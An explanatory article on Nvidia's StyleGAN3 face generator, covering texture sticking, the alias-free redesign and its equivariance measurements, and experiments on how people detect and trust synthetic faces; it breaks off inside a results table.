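# StyleGAN3: Nvidia's alias-free image generator and the detection of synthetic faces

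## What StyleGAN3 is and the fault it was built to fix

StyleGAN3 is an image generator best known for photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist. Karras, Aittala and colleagues introduced it in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) as the successor to StyleGAN2. The two generators produce similar still images but differ in animation. In an animated StyleGAN2 face, hairs and wrinkles tend to stay in place on the screen while the head moves beneath them, a fault the researchers named texture sticking. They traced it to aliasing inside the generator, in which high frequencies appear as lower ones because a signal's samples are too far apart, and redesigned the generator's layers to suppress it.

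Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila of the chipmaker Nvidia published the first StyleGAN in December 2018, and StyleGAN2 followed in December 2019. The StyleGAN3 preprint, by Karras, Miika Aittala, Laine, Erik Härkönen, Janne Hellsten, Jaakko Lehtinen and Aila, came out in June 2021. All seven were at Nvidia, and Härkönen and Lehtinen were also at Aalto University in Finland. Nvidia created the public code repository on 7 October 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Official PyTorch implementation of StyleGAN3*. Six days later, Synced's *NVIDIA’s StyleGAN3 Is Fully Equivariant to Translation and Rotation* (2021) directed readers to the code and trained models. The paper was formally presented in December 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that ran online that year.

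Nvidia released two versions. StyleGAN3-T is equivariant to translation, so shifting a layer's input shifts its output in the same way. StyleGAN3-R is also equivariant to rotation. Nvidia's download page, *StyleGAN3 pretrained models*, offers networks for photographs of human faces, faces in works of art and animal faces, all for non-commercial use. Outside researchers could therefore make StyleGAN3 images without training a network themselves.

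### How a GAN learns

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed the method. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. The discriminator receives generated images and real ones from a training set, and outputs the probability that each is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve.

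The two networks pull a single quantity in opposite directions:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is a latent code, G(z) is the image the generator makes from it, D(·) is the discriminator's probability that an image is real, and E is an average over many examples. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V, by giving real images high probabilities and generated images low ones, and adjusts the generator to lower V. In practice the two take turns. The discriminator's weights change a little on a batch of real and generated images, then the generator's weights change a little in the direction that would have raised the discriminator's scores for its images. The generator never receives a photograph, so it learns about faces only through those scores.

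Training can stall early on, because the discriminator scores crude images so close to zero that the second term is nearly flat and gives the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues instead had the generator maximise log D(G(z)), which has the same end point but gives much stronger gradients at the start. Nvidia used this variant to train StyleGAN on faces.

The best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the densities of real and generated images at x. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the output is one half everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than guess. The proof that training reaches this point assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real training meets neither condition, so a trained GAN's images are not guaranteed to match photographs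 and can still have flaws.

### From a latent code to a face

Older GAN generators took in the latent code at the first layer and passed the result through the remaining layers. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which instead sends the 512-number latent code through a separate eight-layer "mapping network" that converts it to a second code of the same length. The image starts from a 4 × 4 grid of values that is the same for every picture. Eighteen layers then refine the grid, two at each resolution, with the resolution doubling from 4 × 4 up to 1024 × 1024 pixels.

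The second code acts on every layer. Each layer holds a stack of feature maps, grids that record how strongly some visual pattern occurs at each place. The network uses the code to compute a "style" for each layer, which is a scale and an offset for each feature map. A style strengthens or weakens a pattern over the whole picture. The first two StyleGANs also added random noise pixel by pixel at each layer, which the network used to generate details such as the exact position of a hair.

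Karras, Laine and Aila showed the division of labour by mixing two faces. They generated face A but took the styles of some layers from face B:

| Layers with B's styles | What the result took from B |
|---|---|
| Coarse (4 × 4 to 8 × 8) | Pose, face shape, general hair style, eyeglasses |
| Middle (16 × 16 to 32 × 32) | Smaller facial features, hair style, eyes open or closed |
| Fine (64 × 64 to 1024 × 1024) | Mainly colour scheme and fine surface structure |

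When they kept the code and changed only the noise, individual hairs landed in different places while identity and pose stayed the same.

StyleGAN2 kept this plan and fixed visible defects. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) found that most StyleGAN images contained blobs resembling water droplets. They attributed the blobs to the step that normalised each feature map separately. When they replaced that step with a rescaling of the layer's weights, the blobs disappeared.

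The same paper describes an early relative of texture sticking. In videos from the first StyleGAN, teeth and eyes stayed in place as the face turned, then jumped to a new position. In one series of images, the teeth kept facing the camera as the head turned away. The researchers suspected the cause was progressive growing, a training schedule that starts with small images and adds higher-resolution layers in stages. Because each resolution temporarily serves as the final output, its layers learn to produce the sharpest detail they can. StyleGAN2 dropped progressive growing, but the sticking continued in finer texture.

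### Texture sticking as a viewer sees it

When a real head turns, the nose and hair move with it, and each strand moves with the hair. StyleGAN2 builds fine features on top of coarse ones, but the fine features only partly follow the coarse ones in this way. The coarse layers largely determine whether a fine feature is present, but they have much less control over its exact position.

Nvidia's project page, *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks (StyleGAN3)*, shows the result in looping videos. The researchers made them by moving the latent code in small random steps around a central point, which makes the portrait sway and change slightly. In the StyleGAN2 version, hairs and wrinkles seem to stay fixed to the screen while the face moves behind them, whereas in the StyleGAN3 version they move with the skin. Other clips show the same difference in the brushstrokes and cracked paint of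 generated portraits and the fur of generated animals.

The StyleGAN3 paper adds two demonstrations that show the fault in still images. For the first, the researchers took a latent code for an animal's face, generated many images from codes close to it, and averaged them pixel by pixel. The face sits a little differently in each image, so the hairs should fall on different pixels each time and the average should be evenly blurred. With StyleGAN2, much of the fur came out sharp, which means that those hairs stayed on the same pixels even when the head moved.

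For the second demonstration, the researchers cut the same short vertical strip of pixels from each frame of a smooth transition between latent codes and set the strips side by side, so that time runs from left to right. With StyleGAN3, the hairs moved up and down between frames and appeared as wavering lines, while with StyleGAN2 they mostly stayed at the same pixel height and appeared as straight horizontal streaks.

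Both are illustrations, and the researchers hand-picked the latent codes for their videos to make the effect easy to see. The clips show that the fault exists and what it looks like. The numerical scores in the same paper measure how large it is across many images.

Texture sticking is nearly invisible in a single still, because a StyleGAN2 portrait puts each hair in a believable position. The fault shows when the head moves and the hair stays in the same spot, so a viewer with one picture has nothing to compare. The discriminator also scores images one at a time during training, so a generator whose hairs stick to the screen is not directly penalized as long as each frame looks right alone. Fixing texture sticking makes a moving face more convincing, but it gives no strong reason to expect that a StyleGAN3 profile picture will deceive more people than a StyleGAN2 one.

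### The photographs and the score

Most of the faces in this field derive from Flickr-Faces-HQ, or FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs at 1024 × 1024 pixels that Karras, Laine and Aila assembled for the first StyleGAN. They gathered permissively licensed images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, filtered them automatically, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to remove statues, paintings and photos of photos. FFHQ covers a wider range of ages, ethnicities, backgrounds and accessories than the earlier CelebA-HQ set, though its makers acknowledged that it inherits Flickr's biases. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis that compares StyleGAN3 faces with those of two other generators, points out that FFHQ images tend to look like profile photos, with the subject facing the camera.

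Software aligned every FFHQ photograph, rotating and cropping it so that the face is upright and in the middle. This is convenient for training, but it ties facial features to particular pixels, which makes it harder to study whether detail can move freely. For StyleGAN3, the researchers used the uncropped originals to build an unaligned version, FFHQ-U, with the same people and the same number of images. They did not rotate the photographs, so natural tilts of head and camera remain. They also moved each crop off-centre by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the crop's size. The looping portraits on the project page come from generators trained on FFHQ-U.

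To compare generators, researchers mostly rely on the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It measures how far a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of real ones, and lower is better. An existing image classifier, Inception-v3, converts every image in both sets to a list of numbers that describes its visual features. For each set one then computes the average of those lists (μ) and a table of how the numbers vary together (Σ). With 1 for the real set and 2 for the generated set,

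FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

where Tr adds up the diagonal of the table. The first term grows when the typical image differs between the sets. The second grows when the spread differs, for instance because the generator makes too narrow a range of faces. Heusel and colleagues tested the measure by damaging real images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily with the damage. In the StyleGAN2 paper the first StyleGAN scored 4.40 on FFHQ and StyleGAN2 scored 2.84.

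FID is calculated over a whole set of images, usually tens of thousands, so it does not measure whether a person would take any one portrait for a photograph. A viewer may need only one mistake to recognize a fake. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* singles out ears, which are far apart in the picture and should match. FID also does not measure motion, so StyleGAN3 and StyleGAN2 have roughly the same score even though only StyleGAN2 has the sticking fault.

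FID has gaps even as a measure of still-image quality. Karras and colleagues showed two StyleGAN-type generators of cat pictures with an identical FID of 8.53, although one more often produced animals recognisably shaped like cats. They attributed this to the underlying classifiers, which respond more to texture than to shape, whereas people do the reverse. The largest comparison with human judgement came later, in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment* (2023), which collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants to images from 41 models. FID did not track their judgements of realism. It underrated diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, even though participants found the best of these the most realistic. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports the same mismatch on FFHQ faces. FID is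 therefore a poor substitute for human judgement, though it can show fairly well whether a redesign has badly damaged a generator's output.

### Three kinds of evidence, several generators

Researchers have studied StyleGAN3 and similar synthetic faces through signal theory and engineering measurements, experiments on people, and tests of detection software, but not always with the same generator. The engineering measurements compared StyleGAN2 with StyleGAN3-T and StyleGAN3-R, all trained on the same photographs. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid's 2022 experiment, the best known on trust, used StyleGAN2 faces. Tests of software may use either generator, or the diffusion models that have since largely replaced GANs.

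Results from StyleGAN2 are a reasonable guide to how well people can judge still images from StyleGAN3, because the two generators share their training photographs and most of their design, and the fault StyleGAN3 was built to fix barely shows in stills. They are a less certain guide to how well detection software will perform. Software can pick up statistical traces that no viewer would notice, and redesigning the generator's layers may alter those traces. Nvidia warns in its release notes, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, that new generators may pose a new challenge for forensic algorithms.

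## Signal theory and measurements: how the redesign works

Hairs stick to the screen in StyleGAN2 because its layers pass along unintended information about the pixel grid. Karras and colleagues identified three main sources of this information: image borders, the random noise at each pixel, and aliasing. The first two were fairly easy to remove, and most of the redesign deals with aliasing.

### How position leaks into the layers

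A layer that combines each value with its neighbours needs values beyond the edge of the picture, and networks usually use zeros. These zeros alter the values near the edge, and after several layers their influence reaches far enough inwards to indicate absolute position. The noise is tied to individual pixels, so any detail the network builds on it also stays in place.

Aliasing enters in two places. One is upsampling, which increases a feature map's resolution. The crudest method copies each value into a 2 × 2 block, which leaves a regular difference between odd and even columns at every doubling of the resolution. A network that combines these differences from all scales can work out a pixel's exact column, much as binary digits together specify a number. Smoother methods such as bilinear interpolation weaken the differences but don't remove them.

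The other place is the nonlinearity, a simple function that the network applies to each value separately. The designers could not leave nonlinearities out, because without them a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

Even faint aliasing matters, because training strengthens any signal that helps the generator produce convincing texture. Karras and colleagues found that their networks amplified the slightest aliasing, and that this happened with every upsampling filter commonly used in deep learning.

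### Feature maps as continuous signals

On a bare grid of numbers there is no obvious way to move the contents by half a pixel. The Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem supplies one. If a signal contains only frequencies below s/2, then evenly spaced samples, s of them per unit of length, determine it completely. To recover the signal between the samples, one places on each sample a copy of the function

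sinc(sx) = sin(πsx) / (πsx)

scaled by the sample's value, and adds up the copies. Each copy equals 1 at its own sample and 0 at all the others, so the sum passes through every sample. For an image, the function is the product of one sinc across and one down.

Karras and colleagues treat this continuous signal as the thing on which the network operates, and the stored grid as a way of encoding it. Each layer then has two descriptions: an operation on the grid and a matching operation f on the continuous signal. If t is a shift or a rotation, the layer is equivariant to it when

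t ∘ f = f ∘ t

Transforming the signal after the layer must give the same result as transforming it before. The layer must also not create any frequencies above half the output's sampling rate, because the output grid could not represent them. If every layer meets both conditions, moving the coarse features of a face moves the hairs by the same amount, down to fractions of a pixel.

Convolution, one of a generator's four basic operations, replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights everywhere. It creates no new frequencies, and shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, so it needs no change to handle translation. Rotation requires weights that are the same in all directions, which an ordinary 3 × 3 block of learned weights does not guarantee.

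Ideal upsampling samples the continuous signal more densely without changing it, so later layers can add finer detail. In practice, the network inserts zeros between the samples and then applies a low-pass filter, which blocks high frequencies. Inserting zeros creates mirrored copies of the signal's spectrum above the old frequency limit, and a weak filter leaves part of them behind. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mirrored artefacts in networks that generate sound.

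To downsample, the network first filters out the frequencies that the coarser grid cannot represent, then discards samples. With an ideal filter, this process is equivariant to shifts. Equivariance to rotation also requires the filter to block the same frequencies in every direction.

The nonlinearity is the only one of the four operations that creates new frequencies. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. StyleGAN uses a variant that shrinks negative values instead. Applied to the continuous signal, any such function is equivariant because it treats every point the same way, regardless of position. But it creates a sharp corner wherever the signal crosses zero, which introduces arbitrarily high frequencies.

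### A worked example of aliasing

Take a sine wave of frequency 3 and sample it at a rate of 10, so that the grid can hold frequencies below 5. With ω for the sine's angular frequency, Gu and colleagues give the result of passing such a wave through ReLU as a series:

ReLU(sin ωt) = 1/π + ½ sin ωt − (2/π) · [cos(2ωt)/3 + cos(4ωt)/15 + cos(6ωt)/35 + …]

The largest new component has frequency 6, twice the original, and an amplitude of 2/(3π), or about 0.21 times the sine's. Ten samples per unit are too few to represent it. At the nth sample, cos(2π · 6n/10) equals cos(2π · 4n/10), so the component shows up as a wave of frequency 4, an effect engineers call folding.

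When the sine of frequency 6 shifts right by a small distance d, the false wave of frequency 4 also shifts left by 1.5d instead of moving with it. The pattern that reaches the next layer therefore depends on where the sine lies relative to the sample points, and the network can use this to attach detail to the grid.

StyleGAN3 avoids most of this by raising the resolution temporarily. It upsamples the signal to a rate of 20, applies the nonlinearity there, filters out everything above 5 and returns to a rate of 10. With an ideal filter, the first four new components behave as follows:

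| True frequency | Size relative to the sine | Appears at, with ReLU at rate 10 | With ReLU at rate 20, then filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.21 | 4 | Removed |
| 12 | 0.04 | 2 | Folds to 8, removed |
| 18 | 0.02 | 2 | Folds to 2, remains |
| 24 | 0.01 | 4 | Folds to 4, remains |

The strongest folded component falls from about 0.21 to 0.02 of the sine's amplitude. Some aliasing remains because ReLU produces an endless series of components, some of which always fold back into the range that the filter lets through. Gu and colleagues report that removing aliasing effectively in audio typically requires raising the sampling rate four- or eightfold, whereas Karras and colleagues found a twofold increase sufficient for their images.

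### Measuring equivariance in decibels

To measure how well a whole generator meets the condition, Karras and colleagues make the same picture in two ways. They shift the generator's input and then generate the image, and they generate the image and then shift it. A perfectly equivariant generator gives identical results. The score for translation, EQ-T, expresses the difference in decibels:

EQ-T = 10 · log₁₀( I² / E[(g(t(z₀); w) − t(g(z₀; w)))²] )

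Here g is the part of the generator that builds the image, z₀ is its input grid, w is the converted latent code, t is the shift, and I = 2 is the full range of pixel values, from −1 to +1. E is the average over 50,000 random combinations of face and shift, counting only pixels present in both versions. The shifts are up to an eighth of the image's width in each direction. EQ-R applies the same comparison to rotations by a random angle.

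Higher scores are better, and the scale is logarithmic. On the usual scale of 0 to 255 brightness levels, a score of q decibels corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) error of 255 × 10^(−q/20). A score of 16.23 dB means an error of about 39 levels, which is plainly visible, and 63.01 dB means about 0.2 levels. The researchers judged from their videos that results look good above roughly 50 dB for translation and at about 40 dB for rotation.

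EQ-T tests shifts of whole pixels in the final image. These shifts are fractions of a sample in the coarse layers, but a generator could still fail when the final image moves by part of a pixel. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fractional shifts. StyleGAN3-T scored 46.40 dB and StyleGAN3-R scored 45.92 dB. Both scores are close to the highest the test can measure, because shifting a finished image by part of a pixel introduces its own errors.

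### From StyleGAN2 to StyleGAN3, one change at a time

The researchers converted StyleGAN2 into StyleGAN3 in steps. After each step, they trained a generator on FFHQ-U, a dataset of unaligned face photographs, at 256 × 256 pixels. Lower FID scores are better.

| Configuration | EQ-T (dB) | EQ-R (dB) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: StyleGAN2 | – | – | 5.14 |
| B: Fourier features as input | 16.23 | 10.81 | 4.79 |
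| C: noise removed | 15.81 | 10.84 | 4.54 |
| D: simpler network | 19.47 | 10.41 | 5.21 |
| E: margins and better upsampling | 24.62 | 10.97 | 6.02 |
| F: filtering around each nonlinearity | 30.60 | 10.81 | 6.35 |
| G: lower filter cutoffs | 43.90 | 10.84 | 4.78 |
| H: movable input | 45.20 | 10.61 | 4.64 |
| T: filters set layer by layer (StyleGAN3-T) | 63.01 | 13.12 | 4.62 |
| R: rotation equivariance (StyleGAN3-R) | 66.65 | 40.48 | 4.50 |

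StyleGAN2 has no equivariance score because its input is a learned 4 × 4 grid, which has no exact shifted version. Configuration B replaces the grid with Fourier features, a set of smooth waves that extend in all directions and can be shifted or rotated exactly. This made it possible to measure how far the old design was from equivariance.

Removing the noise in C did not help by itself, presumably because the other sources of position information remained. When the researchers put the noise back into the finished StyleGAN3-T, EQ-T fell from 63.01 to 24.46 dB. The gain shown in the table for each step thus depends partly on which other sources had already been removed.

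Configuration D cuts the mapping network from eight layers to two and drops several of StyleGAN2's training aids and shortcut connections. Configuration E adds a 10-pixel margin around the image at every layer, which keeps the artificial border away from the visible area. It also replaces bilinear upsampling with a truncated sinc filter that spans six input pixels. Configuration F wraps each nonlinearity in the temporary doubling of resolution described above. This sequence ran very slowly in standard software, so the team wrote its own GPU code, which made training about ten times faster.

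By configuration F, translation equivariance (EQ-T) had nearly doubled in decibels since B, but FID had worsened to 6.35. The researchers suspected that the new constraints had restricted what the feature maps could contain. A practical filter cannot switch from passing to blocking at a single frequency, so a filter with its cutoff exactly at the grid's limit lets through some frequencies just above it. Configuration G therefore lowers the cutoff in all but the highest-resolution layers. This removes detail that the early layers do not need, while keeping it in the last ones, which need it to produce a crisp picture. With this change, EQ-T rose to 43.90 dB and FID fell to 4.78, better than the original StyleGAN2.

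Configuration H lets the latent code shift and rotate the input waves, so that each face can have its own position and tilt. Configuration T no longer uses the same filter design throughout the network. The coarsest layers carry strong frequencies close to their limit and need the most suppression, so T gives them much gentler filter slopes and enough spare resolution to accommodate those slopes. In the first layer, suppression of unwanted frequencies rises from 42 to 480 dB, and the visible artefacts that remained in H disappear.

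StyleGAN3-R needs two further changes. It replaces the 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 ones, which cover a single position and so have no direction, and doubles the number of feature maps to make up for the lost capacity. It also uses a circular downsampling filter in all but the last two layers. With these changes, EQ-R rose from 13.12 to 40.48 dB. Training this version tended to collapse early, so the researchers blurred all the images the discriminator received, reducing the blur to zero over the first 200,000 images.

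Quadrupling the resolution around each nonlinearity, instead of doubling it, raised StyleGAN3-R's translation equivariance (EQ-T) from 66.65 dB to 74.21 dB but made training take 2.31 times as long. The extra computation would have had no visible benefit, because at 66.65 dB the typical error is already about a tenth of one brightness level.

### Results at full size, and what they cost

The researchers then trained both versions on six sets of images, at 512 or 1024 pixels. The baseline was StyleGAN2 with Fourier features, configuration B. These are the FID scores:

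| Training images | StyleGAN2 baseline | StyleGAN3-T | StyleGAN3-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ-U (faces, unaligned) | 3.79 | 3.67 | 3.66 |
| FFHQ (faces, aligned) | 2.70 | 2.79 | 3.07 |
| MetFaces-U (faces in art, unaligned) | 18.98 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| MetFaces (faces in art, aligned) | 15.22 | 15.11 | 15.33 |
| AFHQv2 (animal faces) | 4.62 | 4.04 | 4.40 |
| Beaches | 5.03 | 4.32 | 4.57 |

Equivariance improved on every dataset, with EQ-T rising from 13.58–18.77 dB for the baseline to 59.33–66.34 dB for the new generators. Image quality, measured by FID, did not improve on all datasets. On the aligned faces of FFHQ, the set closest to ordinary profile pictures, both new versions scored slightly worse than the baseline. The project's energy accounts list 18 training runs for these 18 results, so each figure seems to come from a single run, and FID differences of a tenth of a point mean little.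 The equivariance gains are far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

On FFHQ at 1024 pixels, the baseline took 1,106 GPU hours to train, StyleGAN3-T took 1,576 (42 per cent more) and StyleGAN3-R took 2,248 (103 per cent more), although the new generators have fewer parameters. Yet the paper describes StyleGAN3 as only marginally more demanding to train. That description fits its electricity figures better, since one run of StyleGAN3-R used 0.9 megawatt hours, against 0.7 for StyleGAN2. The whole project used about 92 GPU years and 225 megawatt hours over 1,876 training runs, and about 70 per cent of the electricity went to exploratory work.

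### Coordinates on the face, and remaining faults

Once the generator could no longer use the pixel grid, it learned a coordinate system that moves with the head. In the examples that Karras and colleagues show, StyleGAN2's feature maps all seem to record how strong a pattern is at each place, while some of StyleGAN3's maps record phase, the position within a repeating wave. These waves follow the surface of the face and serve as coordinates, so later layers can attach a hair to a spot on the skin. The patterns look somewhat clearer in StyleGAN3-R. This evidence comes from visual inspection of a few selected maps.

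Teeth still do not move correctly when a StyleGAN3 head turns. The researchers changed only the generator. They suspect that the discriminator, which can still use pixel positions, learned to favour front teeth at certain places in the picture. An equivariant discriminator might help, but they did not build one.

The method also assumes that the training pictures are free of bad aliasing. A black-and-white cartoon with jagged edges cannot move smoothly by a fraction of a pixel and keep every pixel purely black or white. Low-quality JPEGs and retro pixel art cause similar conflicts. The original AFHQ animal photographs had enough stair-step artefacts to disrupt training, so the team used a version with better resampling. On the beach photographs, the new generators seemed to render a smaller range of scene layouts properly, possibly because the noise had been removed.

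### What became of the method

Image editors had reason to want StyleGAN3 because hair in an edited video must move with the head. In *Third Time's the Charm?*, Alaluf, Patashnik and colleagues (2022) found that a StyleGAN3 trained only on aligned faces could still produce shifted and tilted ones, because the user can move its input waves directly. They used this to edit real video with less texture sticking. But in the converted latent code, where editors usually work, changing one attribute, such as a smile, tended to alter others. On a disentanglement score, where higher is better, this code got 0.47 in StyleGAN3 and 0.54 in StyleGAN2. Editing the styles of the separate layers worked better, scoring 0.89 in StyleGAN3 and 0.75 in StyleGAN2.

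Larger GANs first adopted StyleGAN3's design and then dropped it. *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) used the layers of StyleGAN3-T to generate images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of many kinds of objects. Plain StyleGAN3 scored a poor FID of 53.57 there in a short training test at 128 pixels, and StyleGAN3-R produced kaleidoscope-like patterns. A new training method brought FID down to 12.24. The method included progressive growing, which StyleGAN2's designers had abandoned because of sticking. With alias-free layers, progressive growing lowered EQ-T only from 55 to 48 dB.

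A year later, Sauer, Karras and colleagues (2023), three of whom had helped design StyleGAN3, returned to StyleGAN2's layers for *StyleGAN-T*, which generates images from text prompts. They argued that the successful text-to-image models of the time were not equivariant, and that equivariance requires extra computation and makes assumptions about training data that large image collections tend to violate.

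StyleGAN3's filtered nonlinearity has also been used outside image generation. *BigVGAN* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) put it into a GAN that generates speech and music, where it reduced high-frequency artefacts, though alias-free upsampling made the large models collapse in training. *Convolutional Neural Operators for robust and accurate learning of PDEs* (Raonić, Molinaro and colleagues, 2023) used the same upsample–activate–downsample sequence in a network that approximates solutions of physical equations, such as those for fluid flow. The network had the lowest or joint lowest error on seven of eight benchmarks when the test data resembled the training data. *Translation Invariance of Neural Operators for the FitzHugh-Nagumo Model* (2026) applies this architecture to a standard model of electrical activity in cells.

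The idea was harder to apply to diffusion models. Many of them work on a compressed version of the image and use a decoder to turn the result into pixels. *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that StyleGAN3's filters are not enough for these models. Training partly undid the filters' effect. A decoder with the filters scored 29.02 dB on a shift test with random weights, but only 24.61 dB after training. Aliasing also builds up over the repeated denoising steps. Self-attention, which compares every part of an image with every other part, is another obstacle because its result changes when a shift pushes some parts out of the frame.

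The remedy was a training penalty for any difference between the output for a shifted input and the shifted output for the original input. The model also compares each shifted picture with one fixed reference picture instead of with itself. On FFHQ at 256 pixels, the full system had a shift score of 28.06 dB, against 14.15 dB for a version whose denoising network had the filters but was trained without the penalty. FID worsened from 14.91 for the ordinary model to 19.05, a clearer loss of image quality than StyleGAN3 had shown.

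Other researchers have sought the same property by different methods. *EQ-VAE* (2025) trains the compressed representation, without special filters, to respond consistently when the image is rescaled or rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) uses linear attention, a simpler form of attention, to make vision transformers (image networks built on attention) insensitive to fractional shifts.

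Video generators still render fine detail inconsistently from frame to frame. *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) traces flicker in small text and dense structures to the decoder of Wan2.1, a video model with 14 billion parameters. Replacing the decoder with a single linear layer lowered the error between motion-aligned frames by at least 23 per cent.

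## Experiments on people: recognition and trust

### Nightingale and Farid's StyleGAN2 faces

Nightingale and Farid ran three experiments for their 2022 paper, and all 400 of their synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2. The set had equal numbers of men and women, and of Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces. The researchers left out faces with obvious defects and matched each remaining face with a similar-looking photograph from FFHQ.

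In the first experiment, 315 people each looked at 128 faces, half of them real, and decided with no time limit which were synthetic. They were right 48.2 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. Another 219 people first studied examples of the flaws that generators leave behind, then were told after each face whether they had answered correctly. They were right 59.0 per cent of the time, but their accuracy did not improve during the session, so the tutorial probably helped more than the feedback did.

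In the third experiment, 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy). Synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and real ones 4.48. Scientific American reported that the researchers had expected synthetic faces to score lower.

Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* describes a difference of only 0.34 points between the average ratings, equivalent to one extra point for about one in three synthetic faces. Both averages were slightly above the middle of the scale, so raters found both sets mildly trustworthy. Each person gave 128 ratings, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect size was 0.49 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call medium.

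### The averageness explanation

Nightingale and Farid suggested that synthetic faces look more like average faces, which people tend to trust. The idea draws on face-space theory, in which the brain places each face according to how much it differs from an average face. Typical faces cluster near the centre, where they seem familiar but are hard to remember, while distinctive faces lie further out. A generator learns the most common features of its training photographs best, so its faces may fall closer to the centre than real ones.

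Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, began by splitting Nightingale and Farid's recognition data by race. Viewers judged White synthetic faces to be human 69.5 per cent of the time and White real faces 52.2 per cent of the time. For all other faces, the rates were 50.5 and 51.3 per cent. The near-chance overall score therefore hid a strong effect for White faces, which the researchers named AI hyperrealism. They noted that about 69 per cent of the faces in StyleGAN2's training set were White.

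The effect appeared again when 124 White Americans viewed the White faces. They judged 65.9 per cent of the synthetic faces and 51.1 per cent of the real ones to be human. Those who misjudged the most synthetic faces tended to be the most confident.

To find out why, the researchers had 610 other people rate the same faces on 14 qualities, without telling them that some were synthetic. The raters found the synthetic faces more average, familiar and attractive, and less memorable. Viewers in the first experiment had evidently taken good proportions, familiarity and low memorability as signs of a real person, although these were more common in the synthetic faces. A statistical model that used the 14 ratings could tell synthetic faces from real ones with 94 per cent accuracy, which shows that the differences were visible to people.

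This supports averageness less than it may appear to, because in a model that included the other qualities, how average a face looked did not predict whether viewers judged it human. Miller and colleagues did not measure trust.

*Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) tested the explanation more directly on 1,200 faces: 400 photographs, 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Software located 478 points on each face and measured their distance from the average real face of the same gender and race. Both synthetic sets were closer to the average than the photographs were. But within each set, more average faces were no harder to classify correctly, for any combination of gender and race.

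More average faces received higher trust ratings in 10 of the 24 combinations of source, gender and race, and lower ratings in one. The link was strongest for StyleGAN2's images of White women, whose trust ratings rose by 0.66 points for each standard deviation increase in averageness.

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that averageness could explain less than half of the difference in trust between StyleGAN2 and real faces. StyleGAN2 faces were about half a standard deviation more average than real ones, and across their eight groups trust rose by about 0.29 points per standard deviation, so the extra averageness would add about 0.15 points. The measurement covers only the geometry of the face, so skin texture, hair or lighting could account for some of the rest.

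### The direct test of StyleGAN3

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people on 80 StyleGAN3 faces and 80 photographs from FFHQ. Of the participants, 283 were super-recognizers, people who had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more face recognition tests. The other 381 were controls from the recruitment site Prolific and the researchers' own volunteer database.

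In the main task, viewers saw one face at a time and had up to ten seconds to answer "real" or "not real". Untrained controls spotted about 30 per cent of the synthetic faces, and untrained super-recognizers spotted 41 per cent.

A low score of this kind can arise because viewers cannot tell the faces apart, or because they answer "real" to nearly everything. Sensitivity, written d', separates the two:

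d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of synthetic faces that a viewer calls "not real", and F is the share of real faces that the viewer wrongly calls "not real". The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Someone who calls 30 per cent of all faces "not real", regardless of what they show, has equal H and F and therefore a d' of zero. A second figure, the criterion, captures the habit:

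c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In this study, a positive c means a leaning towards "real".

The Prolific controls had an average d' of −0.49 and a c of 0.34. A viewer with exactly those values would call 28 per cent of the synthetic faces and 46 per cent of the photographs "not real". The controls leaned towards answering "real", but that bias cannot explain why they doubted photographs more often than synthetic faces. Guessing cannot explain it either, because it would give a d' near zero. They were detecting some difference between the two sets but taking it as a sign that the synthetic faces were the real ones.

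Gray and colleagues checked this with a second task, in which viewers saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and had to choose the synthetic one. A habit of answering "real" could not affect the score, because every pair contained one of each. Untrained controls chose correctly 42 per cent of the time, again worse than chance.

| Group | Synthetic faces spotted, one at a time | d' | Correct choices in pairs | d' in pairs |
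|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific controls, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 42% | −0.32 |
| Database controls, untrained | 30% | −0.47 | 42% | −0.31 |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 54% | 0.18 |
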